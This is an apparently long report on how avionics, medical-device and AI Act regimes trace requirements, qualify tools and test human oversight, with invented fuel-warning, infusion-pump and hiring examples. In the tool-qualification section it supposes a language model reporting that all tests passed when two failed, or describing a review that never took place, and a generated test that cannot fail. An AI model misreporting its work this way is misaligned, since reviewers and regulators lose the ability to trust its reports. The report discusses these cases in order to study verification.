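There may also be no agreed right answer. They give the example of a provider that adopts the four-fifths rule, under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of another's. If a company invites three of ten women and four of ten men to interview, the ratio is 75%. Inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. The overseer may still consider the selection fair, and EU discrimination law doesn't bind anyone to the provider's threshold.

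Inserted errors avoid part of this problem because the tester chooses cases with a clear answer, such as a tool misreading ten years' experience on a CV as one year. They are less useful for disputed judgements about fairness. They also can't show what catch rate is good enough, and *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) notes that there is no ground truth for "safe enough".

Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but doubt that legislators or standards bodies would require such costly testing for every high-risk system. Walter (2023), writing about the draft Act, argued more firmly that nobody should rely on oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm. That seems right for any system whose remaining risk is acceptable only because a person is supposed to catch its errors.

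European standards could settle some of these questions. A draft of the logging part of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) was out for comment in May 2026. The Serbian standards body ISS (2026) listed the part on transparency and human oversight as a new project in March.

### Which records would inform a regulator?

The most useful record is the result of a test that inserts errors into the cases reviewed by the people who do the job, using their normal screen and workload. It should include the number and type of errors, how rare they were among ordinary cases, whether the reviewers knew about the test, and both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. The type of error matters because any team would score well on a test made up of obvious ones.

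The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends regular tests of this kind, with a record of how accurately and quickly staff respond. The EDPS, the data protection authority for EU institutions, wrote the checklist for self-assessment, not as a formal compliance test. The checklist limits the tests to situations where they harm neither the reviewers' performance nor the people affected. A hiring team, for example, could use fictitious applicants.

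Rechecking decisions that the reviewers accepted can also reveal missed errors. The EDPS suggests checking a sample of the logs, for example 10%, that includes both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. In the invented example, a random tenth of Team B's accepted decisions would contain about 45 errors, while Team A's would contain none. This only works if the second reviewer can recognise the right answer, preferably before seeing the system's answer.

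Time per case is easier to record and can show that no real review took place. A manager who rejects 300 applicants in ten minutes spends an average of two seconds on each. Longer times are weaker evidence that a review did take place, because the manager may have left the page open while doing something else.

A regulator should consider those times alongside the reviewers' workload and authority. The EDPS checklist includes a maximum number of cases per shift and the power to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. Records of reviewers using that power, and of how their managers responded, are better evidence that they have it than a job description.

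Finally, the record should follow each override to its outcome. If a reviewer reverses a rejection and a manager restores it the next day, the log contains an override but the applicant still has no interview. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) suggests asking whether human disagreements feed into updates of the system. If reviewers correct the same misread CV format every week and nobody tells the provider, the oversight helps only the applicants whose cases the reviewers catch.

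A large number of overrides isn't necessarily a good sign either. The EDPS advises that a system that needs frequent human correction to avoid harm shouldn't be used until it's fixed.

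## How does avionics trace requirements and qualify its tools?

DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires companies to link each software requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. It also lets them rely on a tool without checking its output, but only after they show that the tool is dependable enough for the job. The AI Act has no equivalent of this rule about tools, so avionics is a useful model for deciding when a provider could trust a document generator.

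RTCA, a US standards organisation, published DO-178C in December 2011, together with DO-330, which covers tools. DO-178C is not law, and under *AMC 20-115D* (2017), guidance from the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA), a company may use another method if it is equally safe and the agency approves it. A company that follows DO-178C must meet every objective for its software's level, send the agency a set of documents and provide the rest of its evidence on request.

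### Levels and objectives

The software level depends on the worst effect a software failure could have on the aircraft. The annex tables of DO-178C list the objectives for each level. An objective is something the developer must achieve and show, such as making the code comply with its detailed requirements.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Catastrophic, such as the loss of the aircraft | 71 |
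| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 |

Levels A and B have almost the same number of objectives, but level A requires independence for more of them, meaning that someone other than the author does the checking. The number of objectives increases most from level D to level C, partly because level C adds detailed requirements for the software's internal design.

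### From an aircraft requirement to a test

This invented example follows a low-fuel warning in level C software.

| Item | Content |
| --- | --- |
| System requirement | Warn the crew when a tank holds less than 200 kg of fuel |
| High-level software requirement | Turn on the warning within 2 seconds of the measured fuel falling below 200 kg |
| Low-level requirement | Read the sensor every half second and turn on the warning after three readings in a row below 200 kg |
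| Code | The function that counts low readings |
| Test | Lower the simulated fuel from 210 kg to 190 kg and time the warning |
| Result | Warning after 1.5 seconds, with the software version and date |

Each item has a trace link to the one above it and the one below. Engineers can therefore trace from a system requirement to its test result, or from a line of code to the reason it exists, and they find different problems in each direction.

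| Direction | Missing link | What may be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Down | A requirement has no code | Nobody built the function |
| Down | A requirement has no test | Nobody checked the function |
| Up | Code has no requirement | The software does something nobody asked for, or someone forgot to write the requirement |
| Up | A low-level requirement has no parent | A developer added a design decision, which may affect safety |
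| Up | A test has no requirement | The test may check behaviour that the team has since changed |

DO-178C allows low-level requirements without a parent, but the developer must justify them and pass them to the people assessing the aircraft's safety. For example, a software engineer might have added the rule about three readings to prevent false alarms when fuel sloshes around the tank.

Developers also measure how much of the code runs when they test the requirements. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also take every decision both ways, and at level A they must also show that each condition within a decision can change the decision's outcome. If some code never runs, developers must find out why. This check doesn't rely on the trace table, so it can expose unexplained code even if someone has falsely linked that code to a requirement.

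A complete set of links can still connect requirements that conflict. If a developer changes three readings to five, the warning could take 2.5 seconds, which breaks the 2-second requirement, but every link would still be there. To catch the error, a reviewer would have to read both requirements and do the arithmetic, or run the test again.

The test itself may also be worthless. *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025) gives the example of a generated test for a function that converts a sensor reading into a temperature. The test gets its expected answer by calling the same function, so it can never fail. A trace table would still show the requirement as having a passing test.

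DO-178C also depends on work done before the software requirements exist. In *Explicate ’78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) reconstructed the standard's implicit reasoning as a safety case and observed that the standard relies on a separate safety process, the system requirements and the integrity of the recorded data. If 200 kg is too little fuel to reach an airport, every trace link can be correct and the test can pass even though the requirement is wrong.

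### When a tool needs qualification

A tool needs qualification when it eliminates, reduces or automates an activity that DO-178C requires, and nobody verifies its output as the standard prescribes. If people do verify the output, they should catch the tool's mistakes as they would a colleague's.

Three criteria determine how strict the qualification must be:

1. The tool's output becomes part of the aircraft's software, so the tool could introduce an error. An example is a program that generates code from a design.
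2. The tool automates a check and could miss an error, and the team also uses the result to justify cutting some other checking or development work. For example, a program might prove that the code never divides by zero, and the team might then leave out tests or safeguards for that fault.
3. The tool could miss an error, but the team doesn't use it to justify cutting anything beyond the check it automates. An example is a program that compares test results with the expected values.

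The criterion and the software level together give one of five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5.

| Criterion | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Could introduce an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2. Could miss an error, and justifies cutting other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3. Could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

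A company qualifies a tool for a particular use, so it can't buy a "qualified" tool and trust it with everything. Under EASA's guidance on older tools, a company that qualified a checking tool under the previous standard must requalify it if the tool now needs TQL-4, for example because the company wants to use the results to cut other work on level A software. The company must also analyse the effect of any change to the tool or the environment it runs in.

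### A script and a language model

Suppose a team writes a short script that reads requirement numbers from its test files and builds a trace table. The table doesn't become part of the aircraft's software, so the first criterion doesn't apply. The script needs no qualification if engineers check the table against the requirements and tests. But if they rely on its list of untested requirements instead of searching themselves, the script could miss an error, and it would most likely need TQL-5.

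A language model that proposes the links falls under the same rules. The difference is in how hard it would be to qualify.

Even at TQL-5, the team must write down what the tool has to do and show by testing that it does so in the environment where they will use it. For the script, the requirement might be "list every requirement number that appears in no test file". Engineers can test that with a few small projects, including awkward cases such as a misspelled number. For the language model, the requirement would be something like "link each test to the requirement it verifies". Whether a test verifies a requirement is an engineering judgement, so the team can't fully specify the right output in advance. Success on 200 examples is also weak evidence that the model will correctly handle an unusual requirement that resembles none of them.

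The output can vary as well. Charrier (2026), an engineer at the software company Wind River, argues in the talk *AI-Based Tooling* that AI results are always probabilistic and so don't fit a process built on predictability. Charrier also asks whether anyone can estimate how many false links a model would add and how many real ones it would miss. A team can reduce the variation by keeping the model's settings constant, but that doesn't ensure the links are correct.

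Finally, a company that runs a model online may replace it at any time, and the team would then have to assess the tool again. This is probably the easiest problem to solve, because the team could keep a fixed copy of an open model on its own computers.

Better models don't remove the need for checking unless they become almost perfect. If a model gets 99% of 2,000 links right, 20 are wrong, and engineers have to check all 2,000 to find them. Approving or rejecting the model's suggestions doesn't fully verify its output, because engineers must also look for links the model missed. To do that, they have to go through each requirement and ask whether its linked tests are enough.

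Seres, whose company sells language-model tools for this kind of work, describes qualification under DO-330 as "currently not feasible for LLMs". Seres recommends labelling everything a model produces and recording whether a person has reviewed it. These labels and records would also be useful in AI Act files, because a reviewer could see which text nobody had checked.

A team could also avoid the problem by asking a language model to write the script, then testing and qualifying the script. The script would be a small program whose behaviour engineers can specify, and the model's errors would matter only if they remained in it after testing. Later changes to the model wouldn't affect the script.

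The criteria are less helpful for a written report. If a model writes "all 412 tests passed" when two failed, and nobody compares the sentence with the log, it hides an error much as a faulty checking tool would. But a report could also mislead an authority by describing a review that never took place. Neither kind of tool error in the criteria quite describes this, because the false statement wouldn't add an error to the software and the model wasn't checking anything. The company would still be responsible for the statement, and the safest course is to treat the whole report as unverified until someone has compared it with the records.

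### What FAA and other bodies say about generated documents

The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024 by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, states that certification documents "can also be auto generated". The remark is part of a list of possible uses of AI over an aircraft's lifetime, alongside labelling data and inspecting parts in a factory, and does not grant permission. The roadmap gives no example of a generated certification document and no evidence about the accuracy of such documents.

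The FAA also warns in the roadmap that AI-generated content can be "inaccurate, misleading, or entirely false". It holds companies responsible for showing that their products comply, however they produce the evidence. It also planned a policy statement, with a draft due in late 2024, that would tell applicants to disclose any use of AI in their systems or in preparing documents.

The FAA suggests that language models trained on the relevant standards might eventually handle software development, testing and traceability more reliably than people do by hand, since people also make mistakes. But it presents this as a research priority and acknowledges that a model could invent material or fail to meet some criteria. It gives no target date for using language models to write reports in system safety reviews.

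EASA (2026) set out a clearer rule in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September. A tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without that check, the company should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. This is essentially the principle of DO-178C, extended to AI tools throughout aviation.

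The paper doesn't explain how a company would qualify a language model, and guidance on this is still developing. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists trustworthy AI tools as a separate strand of the agency's work for 2024 to 2027. *AI-based Tooling* (2026), from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, points to a draft international standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. Charrier concludes that until the qualification standard changes, "we need a human in the loop".

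Thomas and Wagner (2026), in *Culture Clashes*, reach a similar view about engineering in general. They see substantial benefits in language models but say that, without safeguards, the models are a significant source of development risk. They sort uses by how independently the model acts, how much its output matters and how easily people can inspect that output. Ease of inspection is especially relevant to documents. An engineer can check a proposed trace link by reading two short texts, but confirming that a summary of 400 test reports omits nothing takes much longer.

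These positions all depend on people checking properly. The experiments on human oversight described earlier give good reason to doubt that they always will, particularly when most of the output is right. Graydon and Lehman raised the same concern about generated safety arguments in their NASA survey.

### Documents built from project records

In avionics, documents can already be generated without a language model. Ribeiro, Zenha-Rela and Silva (2025), in *From Waterfallish Aerospace Certification onto Agile Certifiable Iterations*, describe a system they developed over three years with engineers at one aerospace software company. It produces tables of trace links and two of the documents that DO-178C requires: one that sets out the software requirements, and the configuration index, which identifies exactly which items make up a software version.

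The information comes from tools the engineers already use. Jira tracks tasks, IBM DOORS stores requirements, and Bitbucket stores the code and its history. The process works like this:

1. A developer writes new requirements in a code file, using tags that software can recognise.
2. When the developer proposes adding the file to the project, the software copies the requirements into DOORS, which gives each one a number.
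3. The software produces a design document containing the requirements and stores it with the code.
4. With each later change, it updates the trace tables, which show where each item is, when it changed and who was responsible.
5. At the end of a work cycle of up to a month, or before a release, a second program gathers the files and produces the configuration index.
6. People review the package before it goes to the client or the certification authority.

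People still write the requirements, designs, code and tests. The software assembles their work and records how the pieces connect, which leaves little room for invented facts. It can still repeat human errors. If a developer attaches a change to the wrong task, the table will show the wrong link with an accurate name and time beside it.

Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that generating certification documents is feasible and drastically reduces manual work and human error. Their system makes the feasibility claim believable, but they give no measurements of the reductions. They also don't report that an authority has accepted a generated package. They worked with a single company, so other companies may need to adapt the system to their own tools.

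At most stages, the stated purpose of the manual reviews is to check that the package contains all the necessary files. That would catch a missing test report but not a wrong trace link. If nobody checks the links elsewhere, the software that creates them would seem to need qualification. Ribeiro and colleagues don't discuss whether their own programs need it.

A related paper, *CertiA360* (Macedo, Fernandes and Ribeiro, 2025), describes a tool that brings links from similar systems into one database. When someone requests a change, the tool shows which requirements, code and tests the change would affect. In the fuel example, a request to raise the threshold to 250 kg would bring up both software requirements, the function and the test, which would need different fuel values. Macedo and colleagues state explicitly that the tool is a proof of concept and that they haven't qualified it under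 DO-330. Engineers could use it to find affected items more quickly, but they shouldn't assume its list is complete.

### Where the links stop in machine learning

The methods described so far depend on people writing down what software should do and then writing code that does it. In machine learning, much of the software's behaviour comes from training data. A team can require a neural network to recognise a runway from 5 km away, but can't point to the part of the network that meets this requirement.

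The FAA describes the links as broken at this point, because the lowest level of requirements is the trained network itself. The network may consist of thousands of numerical weights, and no weight has a requirement of its own. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of three aerospace companies, identifies a similar problem with measuring how much of the code the tests run. Almost any input uses every part of a neural network to some extent, so a single test can reach 100% coverage.

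| Check on ordinary software | What happens with a neural network |
| --- | --- |
| Follow a requirement down to its code | The link leads to the whole network |
| Look for code that no requirement explains | No individual weight has a requirement, so the search can't single out unwanted behaviour |
| Measure which code the tests run | One test can run all of it |

Some of the old methods still work. Engineers can trace and test the ordinary software that runs the network on the aircraft, and they can record exactly which network they installed.

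In an AI Act file, a trace table for a CV-ranking model can look as complete as one for a fuel warning but contain much less information. A link from "rank applicants by relevant experience" to a model file only identifies the model, so evidence that the model meets the requirement has to come from the data and the tests.

### What aviation bodies propose instead

EASA's main proposal is learning assurance, planned work to find and correct errors in how a model learns from data. In the process Bezzecchi and colleagues describe, developers set requirements for the data, such as which conditions they must cover and how accurate the labels must be, and check the data against them. They record how they produced each model version from the raw data, and test it on separate data that reflect the conditions of use. Then they show that the version installed on the aircraft behaves like the one they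 trained.

For a machine-learning model, trace links run through datasets, labels and training runs as well as requirements and tests. If the model fails to recognise wet runways, engineers can look up how many pictures of wet runways it was trained on. They can't trace the failure to a line of code, but they may find the gap in the data.

EASA also expects developers to put a number on how well the model will work on new data. A simple case shows what this involves. If a model makes no mistakes on n independent test cases, we can find the highest error rate p that is still reasonably consistent with that result by solving

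(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n. After 10,000 cases without a mistake, the true error rate could therefore still be about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. This holds only if the test cases are like those the aircraft will meet. Ten thousand pictures taken in sunshine would tell engineers little about fog.

A joint group from the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International is writing these ideas into a standard called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the US. The two bodies aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but by that month ELISA was reporting a plan to publish at the end of the year. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the group hasn't agreed on what to require for A and B. EASA will also initially refuse applications with a machine-learning component at level A or B.

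Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned that the draft concentrates on how developers build a model instead of how the finished model performs. The agency wants evidence about the installed system, including its expected error, how much its output shifts when the input changes slightly, and whether the data cover every valid input. This concern is reasonable for document generation too. Software can easily record that a developer completed each training step, but a well-documented process can still produce a poor model.

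The FAA is studying another approach with NASA, in which developers argue, with evidence, that their system has three "Overarching Properties". Intent means that the developers have correctly defined what the system should do. Correctness means that the system does it, and innocuity means that anything else it does causes no unacceptable harm.

The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI. In the fuel example, engineers could look for code that had no requirement, but they can't inspect a neural network this way, so they have to test for unwanted behaviour or limit the harm with other equipment. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), a research report for the agency, applies the three properties to a system at the highest software level, but this doesn't mean that the agency has approved such a system.

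The FAA has already agreed on how to certify a simpler system. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins chose a level D function so that a bad recommendation would pose little danger. Its submission described the network, its operating conditions, its training data and process, and the test results. The FAA and Collins then recorded in an approved paper what evidence would show compliance.

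The network replaces a slower conventional algorithm, so engineers should be able to run both on the same flight and compare their outputs. A provider of a hiring tool usually has no such algorithm to compare against. It can trace its training data and repeat its tests, but it still has to define a good recommendation before the test results can mean much.

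## How does medical software link risks to controls, and what do reviewers find?

Makers of medical devices have to link each hazard to a risk control, to the software requirement that implements it, and to the tests that check it. This approach suits an AI Act file better than the avionics one, because DO-178C leaves hazard analysis to a separate safety process. But researchers who examined real submissions in 2013 found serious gaps in the links in almost all of them. Language models can't have caused those gaps, because companies weren't yet using them to write such files.

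### Two standards, one chain

ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. It distinguishes a hazard, which is a possible source of harm, from a hazardous situation, which exposes someone to that hazard. The manufacturer identifies both, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, chooses risk controls and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The manufacturer must revisit those decisions when it receives complaints or other new information about the device.

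For each control, the manufacturer must check that the control exists in the finished device and, separately, that it reduces the risk.

IEC 62304 is a standard for developing and maintaining medical software. If a software failure could injure someone, the manufacturer must link the hazardous situation to the part of the software involved, the specific cause, the control and the test of that control. The standard also sorts software into three safety classes. Class A software poses no unacceptable risk of injury, a failure in class B software could cause a non-serious injury, and a failure in class C software could cause death or serious injury.

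Neither standard is compulsory in the EU. A manufacturer can use other methods if it achieves equivalent safety and performance, according to *Best Practice Guidance for the Submission of Technical Documentation* (2026) from Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices.

### A blocked tube in an infusion pump

An infusion pump pushes medicine through a tube into a patient's vein. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) uses the pump's blockage alarm as an example. The table below follows the same hazard through the chain, with invented figures.

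| Step | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Hazard | The medicine stops flowing |
| Hazardous situation | A blocked tube leaves a patient without the drug that keeps their blood pressure up |
| Harm | The patient's blood pressure falls dangerously low |
| Risk control | An alarm when the pressure in the tube indicates a blockage |
| Software requirement | Sound the alarm within 2 seconds of the pressure reaching the threshold |
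| Test that the control exists | Block the tube and time the alarm (result: 1.2 seconds after the threshold) |
| Test that the control works | Measure the time from blockage to a nurse's response, and compare it with how long the patient can safely wait |

The alarm can pass the test of its existence and still fail to protect the patient. After a blockage, the pump keeps pushing medicine into the tube and the pressure rises gradually. The time it takes to reach the threshold is roughly

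delay = volume pumped into the blocked tube / flow rate

Suppose the pressure reaches the threshold after the pump has pushed in 0.5 ml. That takes 30 seconds at 60 ml an hour, but 30 minutes at 1 ml an hour. The software meets its 2-second requirement in both cases, but the patient on the slow infusion has gone half an hour without the drug.

Now suppose an engineer raises the threshold to reduce false alarms, so the pump has to push in 0.8 ml to reach it. The delays become 48 seconds and 48 minutes. Every link is still in place, and the alarm still passes the 2-second test. Gangopadhyay and colleagues describe a similar change, in which a new threshold delays the alarm at low flow rates. With good links, an engineer could find the hazard and the tests to recheck, but would still have to work out what the change means for the patient.

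The example also includes an assumption that staff rely on the alarm as their main signal of a blockage. Part of this risk control is therefore human oversight, and testing the software alone can't show how quickly nurses respond on a ward full of other alarms.

### Missing and unusable links

In *Strategic Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects*, Mader, Jones and colleagues (2013) examined the trace links in ten submissions that manufacturers had prepared for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They found nine widespread problems that affected regulators' ability to evaluate the products' safety promptly.

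Schloss Dagstuhl's *Software and Systems Traceability for Safety-Critical Projects* (2015), a seminar summary that some of the same researchers wrote, gives more detail. All the manufacturers had made some attempt to follow the FDA's guidance on links, but almost all the submissions had serious deficiencies. These are the main kinds, with invented examples from the pump:

| Flaw | Example |
| --- | --- |
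| Missing path | The file has no links between risk controls and tests |
| Missing link | Other requirements link to tests, but the alarm requirement doesn't |
| Redundant link | The hazard links to the same test directly and through the requirement, and someone updates only one of these |
| Wrong level of detail | The alarm requirement links to a 300-page report instead of one test |

In 2014, Rempel and colleagues compared seven software projects against four guidelines, one each from the car, aviation, medical and space industries. According to Schloss Dagstuhl, they found similar problems, which suggests that the weakness isn't limited to medical devices.

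Ten submissions and seven projects are too few to give a precise rate. Still, the manufacturers in the 2013 study had a strong reason to get their files right, because the FDA would review them.

Even a low error rate adds up over a chain of links. Suppose each hazard needs four links, one to its control, one from the control to the requirement, and one from the requirement to each of the two tests. If each link is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, all four are right for 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of hazards. In a file with 50 hazards, about nine would have at least one wrong link.

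According to the seminar summary, guidelines require trace links for two reasons. The links let a reviewer see how the manufacturer dealt with a particular hazard, and they are an indirect sign that the manufacturer followed good practice throughout development.

Language models make a complete set of links much less useful as a sign of how a manufacturer worked. The manufacturer could generate the whole set the day before submission, even if nobody had thought about the links while designing the device. Reviewers would then have to judge the links by following them to the evidence.

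Better tools would also solve only part of the problem. The summary cites research from 1995 that attributed poor traceability to a lack of tools, poor coordination, little perceived benefit and pressure to release products. Engineers who see no benefit in trace links probably won't check generated ones carefully.

### What notified bodies object to now

In its current guidance, published in April 2026, Team-NB expects the file to show where the manufacturer has implemented each control and where the evidence of its effectiveness is. Reviewers often can't tell which records are meant to show implementation and which are meant to show effectiveness. Team-NB also recommends linking test reports to the numbered risks they address, because a collection of reports doesn't show compliance by itself.

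Several other common faults would survive in a complete trace table, because they concern what an entry means:

| Entry in the risk file | Objection |
| --- | --- |
| A sterilisation test as the control for contamination from reusing a device | The test doesn't control the risk from reuse |
| "Instructions for use" as the control for deliberate misuse | The entry doesn't describe what the manufacturer added to the instructions |
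| A warning as a control | Nobody has tested whether users understand it |
| "Occasional" for a harm that affects between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 patients | A harm to every tenth patient is frequent |
| A risk accepted because it falls in the green area of a chart | The manufacturer must decide on each risk individually, using criteria set beforehand |

Team-NB doesn't give figures for how often reviewers find each fault. A language model could easily produce any of these faults, since each faulty entry fills its field with something plausible.

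Software could help with some other faults, though. Team-NB names incomplete submissions, poor structure and inconsistent information among the most common reasons for delay. A typical inconsistency is that different documents describe the device's intended use differently. A program that inserts the same approved wording everywhere would prevent this without needing a language model.

Under the guidance, manufacturers of devices that contain AI must also describe the training and test data, show that the test data are representative and independent of the training data, and supply the processes and tools they used. Common faults include poorly labelled data and a failure to check fairness for all patient groups.

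These expectations concern AI in the device. The chapters on risk management and software set no separate standard for AI-written text, so it has to meet the same expectations as any other text. For example, the manufacturer must provide complete test reports, because notified bodies don't accept abbreviated ones, and must include the scripts and logs if it used automated testing. A language model can write the summary that Team-NB wants alongside the reports, but the summary can't replace them.

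### Who is responsible for a generated error?

The question came up in May 2026 at a conference of RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Euro Convergence*, reports on a panel with lawyer Erik Vollebregt and two notified body employees, Sebastian Fischer of TÜV SÜD and Tom Patten of GMED. No regulator was on the panel, so the panelists' answers aren't official policy.

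An audience member described a case in which a manufacturer uses AI to write its documents, the notified body misses an error, the device goes on sale and something bad happens. Vollebregt answered that the person who decided what went into the submission is responsible. Patten pointed out that EU device law makes the manufacturer responsible for confirming that its documentation is accurate.

Fischer said that people must make the decisions and base them on the actual documentation, not on an AI model's summary of it. He also called for quality checks to catch AI errors.

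His own organisation does use AI to help review files. TÜV SÜD trained its system, IDAS, on data from manufacturers that volunteered. IDAS checks whether files are complete, compares blocks of text for consistency and recognises references to standards. GMED is working on AI for similar simple tasks. Vollebregt knew of at least three national authorities with projects to use AI in market surveillance, and had noticed that some auditors' questions had become "more polished and also more prolific".

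These uses seem sensible because the checks are tedious and error-prone. But language models are also good at producing complete and consistent text. If a generated file for the infusion pump contained the claim that the alarm "responds promptly at all flow rates" in every relevant place, it would pass a consistency check even if nobody had tested the alarm at 1 ml an hour. The reviewer would have to open the test report to find that out.

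Vollebregt also imagined manufacturers' and notified bodies' AI systems settling simple matters between themselves and referring harder ones to people. TÜV SÜD is considering letting its system communicate with manufacturers' systems. This could save a lot of time on missing pages and outdated references. Relying on such exchanges to check risk controls would be more dangerous, because both models may misread the same thing in the same way, and no disagreement would then prompt a closer look.

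### What would the FDA expect of a tool that drafts records?

The FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) is the nearest medical equivalent to tool qualification in avionics. The agency finalised this guidance in September 2025 and reissued it in February 2026, a day after new US quality rules took effect. The guidance isn't binding, but the rules it is based on require manufacturers to validate the software they use in production or in their quality management system, which is the set of procedures and records they use to make sure their devices meet specifications.

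The guidance names AI tools among the software it can apply to. A manufacturer works through four steps:

1. Identify how it will use each function of the software. Keeping a required quality record counts as direct use in the quality system, while general record-keeping counts as support.
2. Ask what would happen if the function failed. The risk is high if the failure could cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety.
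3. Choose tests and other checks in proportion to that risk.
4. Record the intended use, the risk, the tests, any problems, the conclusion, and who did the work and when.

Human review can change the answer to the second question. In one example from the guidance, software orders materials for a factory. The risk is high if the software also checks the materials before anyone uses them, but not if a qualified person does.

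The FDA's four longer examples cover systems for handling defective products, training records, data analysis and product development. None of them is a language model that writes text, but the same reasoning would probably lead to these results:

| What the tool does | What people do with the output | Likely risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drafts staff training records | Managers use them to track who has completed a course | Not high |
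| Drafts complaint records | An employee compares each draft with the original complaint before signing | Not high |
| Drafts complaint records and marks the serious ones | Staff investigate only the complaints it marks | High |
| Drafts instructions that patients need to use a device safely | The company publishes them | High |

If the risk isn't high, the manufacturer could test the tool informally. An employee might try awkward cases, such as a letter that mentions two devices or describes an injury only in the last line, and record what went wrong.

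For high-risk uses, the FDA suggests considering scripted tests, which have expected results written in advance. For a language model, facts would work better than exact wording as expected results. The manufacturer could take 50 complaints for which it knows the device number, date and injury, and run each one through the model several times to see whether the output changes. Even if every record is right, by the 3/n rule from the avionics section, errors could still affect up to about 6% of complaints, or about 60 records a year for a company with 1,000 complaints a year.

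While using the software, the manufacturer also has to keep it fit for its intended use, so a new underlying model would need a new assessment, as it would in avionics.

The guidance puts the most effort where a failure could hurt someone. That is a reasonable priority for device safety, but it is less help in deciding whether to trust a record. In the training-records example, a failure would damage the integrity of the quality record, but the risk isn't classed as high because the failure wouldn't foreseeably make anyone less safe. A drafting tool could therefore get only light testing and still fill a company's files with false statements.

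A tool's category also depends heavily on how the manufacturer describes the work people do to check it. If the manufacturer says that an employee compares each draft with the original, the tool moves into the lower category, but the experiments on human oversight described earlier suggest that employees may miss many of the errors. The FDA lets manufacturers count ongoing monitoring as part of their assurance. For a drafting tool, that could mean regularly comparing a sample of signed records with the original complaints.

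The FDA recommends using system logs and audit trails as evidence instead of paper copies or screenshots. This recommendation favours tools that link to an original record over tools that restate its contents.

The guidance doesn't cover the software in the device itself, such as the pump's alarm. The analysis it describes is also separate from the one in ISO 14971, so validating a tool that drafts risk files wouldn't show that the risks in those files are acceptable.

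### Keeping the sources attached

In August 2026, Gangopadhyay and colleagues, most of whom work at the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, published a proposal for using language models in medical risk files. They first reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering. Of these, 38 relied mainly on writing good prompts, and 26 discussed ideas without fully implementing them. They cite only three papers that deal directly with the safety analysis of medical devices.

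Their proposal is to treat everything the model writes as a suggestion and store it with its sources, assumptions and review history. For the infusion pump, the process would work like this:

1. Software collects the requirements, earlier risk analyses, test results and complaints, and keeps track of their versions.
2. An engineer changes the alarm threshold, and the software retrieves the items linked to it.
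3. A language model suggests that a late alarm may leave the patient without enough medicine, and states its reasons and assumptions.
4. Automated checks flag weak sources, duplicates, contradictions and disagreements between models.
5. An expert reads the sources, accepts, rejects or edits the suggestion, and records why.

In the example, the expert merges the suggestion with an existing entry about blockages because the change adds a new cause to a hazard the file already covers. A reviewer could later see both the decision and the reason for it, which would be far more informative than a finished, signed paragraph.

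The proposal has no results yet. The researchers plan to test the framework in a project called MedSafe, on at least two devices whose safety files aren't public and so are less likely to be in the model's training data. They will compare the framework with a language model that has only a prompt and with one that can also look up documents. They will measure the share of expert-identified hazards that each system finds, the share of unsupported statements and the time experts spend on review. They wouldn't count the framework as a success if it only identified more hazards.

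This would be a much better test than comparing generated text with human text, but it would have gaps. If the experts overlook a hazard when they write the reference analysis, the model gets no credit for finding it, though a separate rating of correctness might reveal this. The planned measures also don't directly count how many wrong suggestions experts accept. The researchers could measure this by deliberately adding false suggestions, as in the oversight tests described earlier.

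A link alone doesn't show that the source supports the statement, so under the plan experts grade the support as direct, partial, absent or contradictory. A provider could use the same four grades for any generated document, including an Annex IV file.

### Avionics, medical devices and the AI Act

Outside review is more common for medical devices than for most high-risk AI systems. According to BSI's *MDR Documentation Submission* (2026), a notified body generally has to assess the technical documentation for EU devices in class IIa and above (all but the lowest risk class). Custom-made devices are an exception.

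| | Avionics | Medical software | AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the company must link | Requirements, code and tests | Hazards, risk controls, software requirements and tests | No set chain of links, but the file must describe risk management, data and testing |
| Who checks the file | The company and the aviation authority | In the EU, a notified body for most classes; in the US, the FDA for devices that need its review | The provider alone for most listed uses, such as hiring; a notified body for some systems |
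| How the rules treat tools | The company must qualify a tool if it replaces a required activity and nobody verifies the output | The company must validate tools in its quality system in proportion to the risk | No specific rule for tools that write the file |

A provider of a hiring tool could adopt the medical chain anyway. If it removes names from CVs, as in the earlier example, it could link that control to the risk of rejecting qualified women. It could also link the control to two separate tests, one to check that the control exists and another to check that it works.

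## What have generated documents got wrong in practice?

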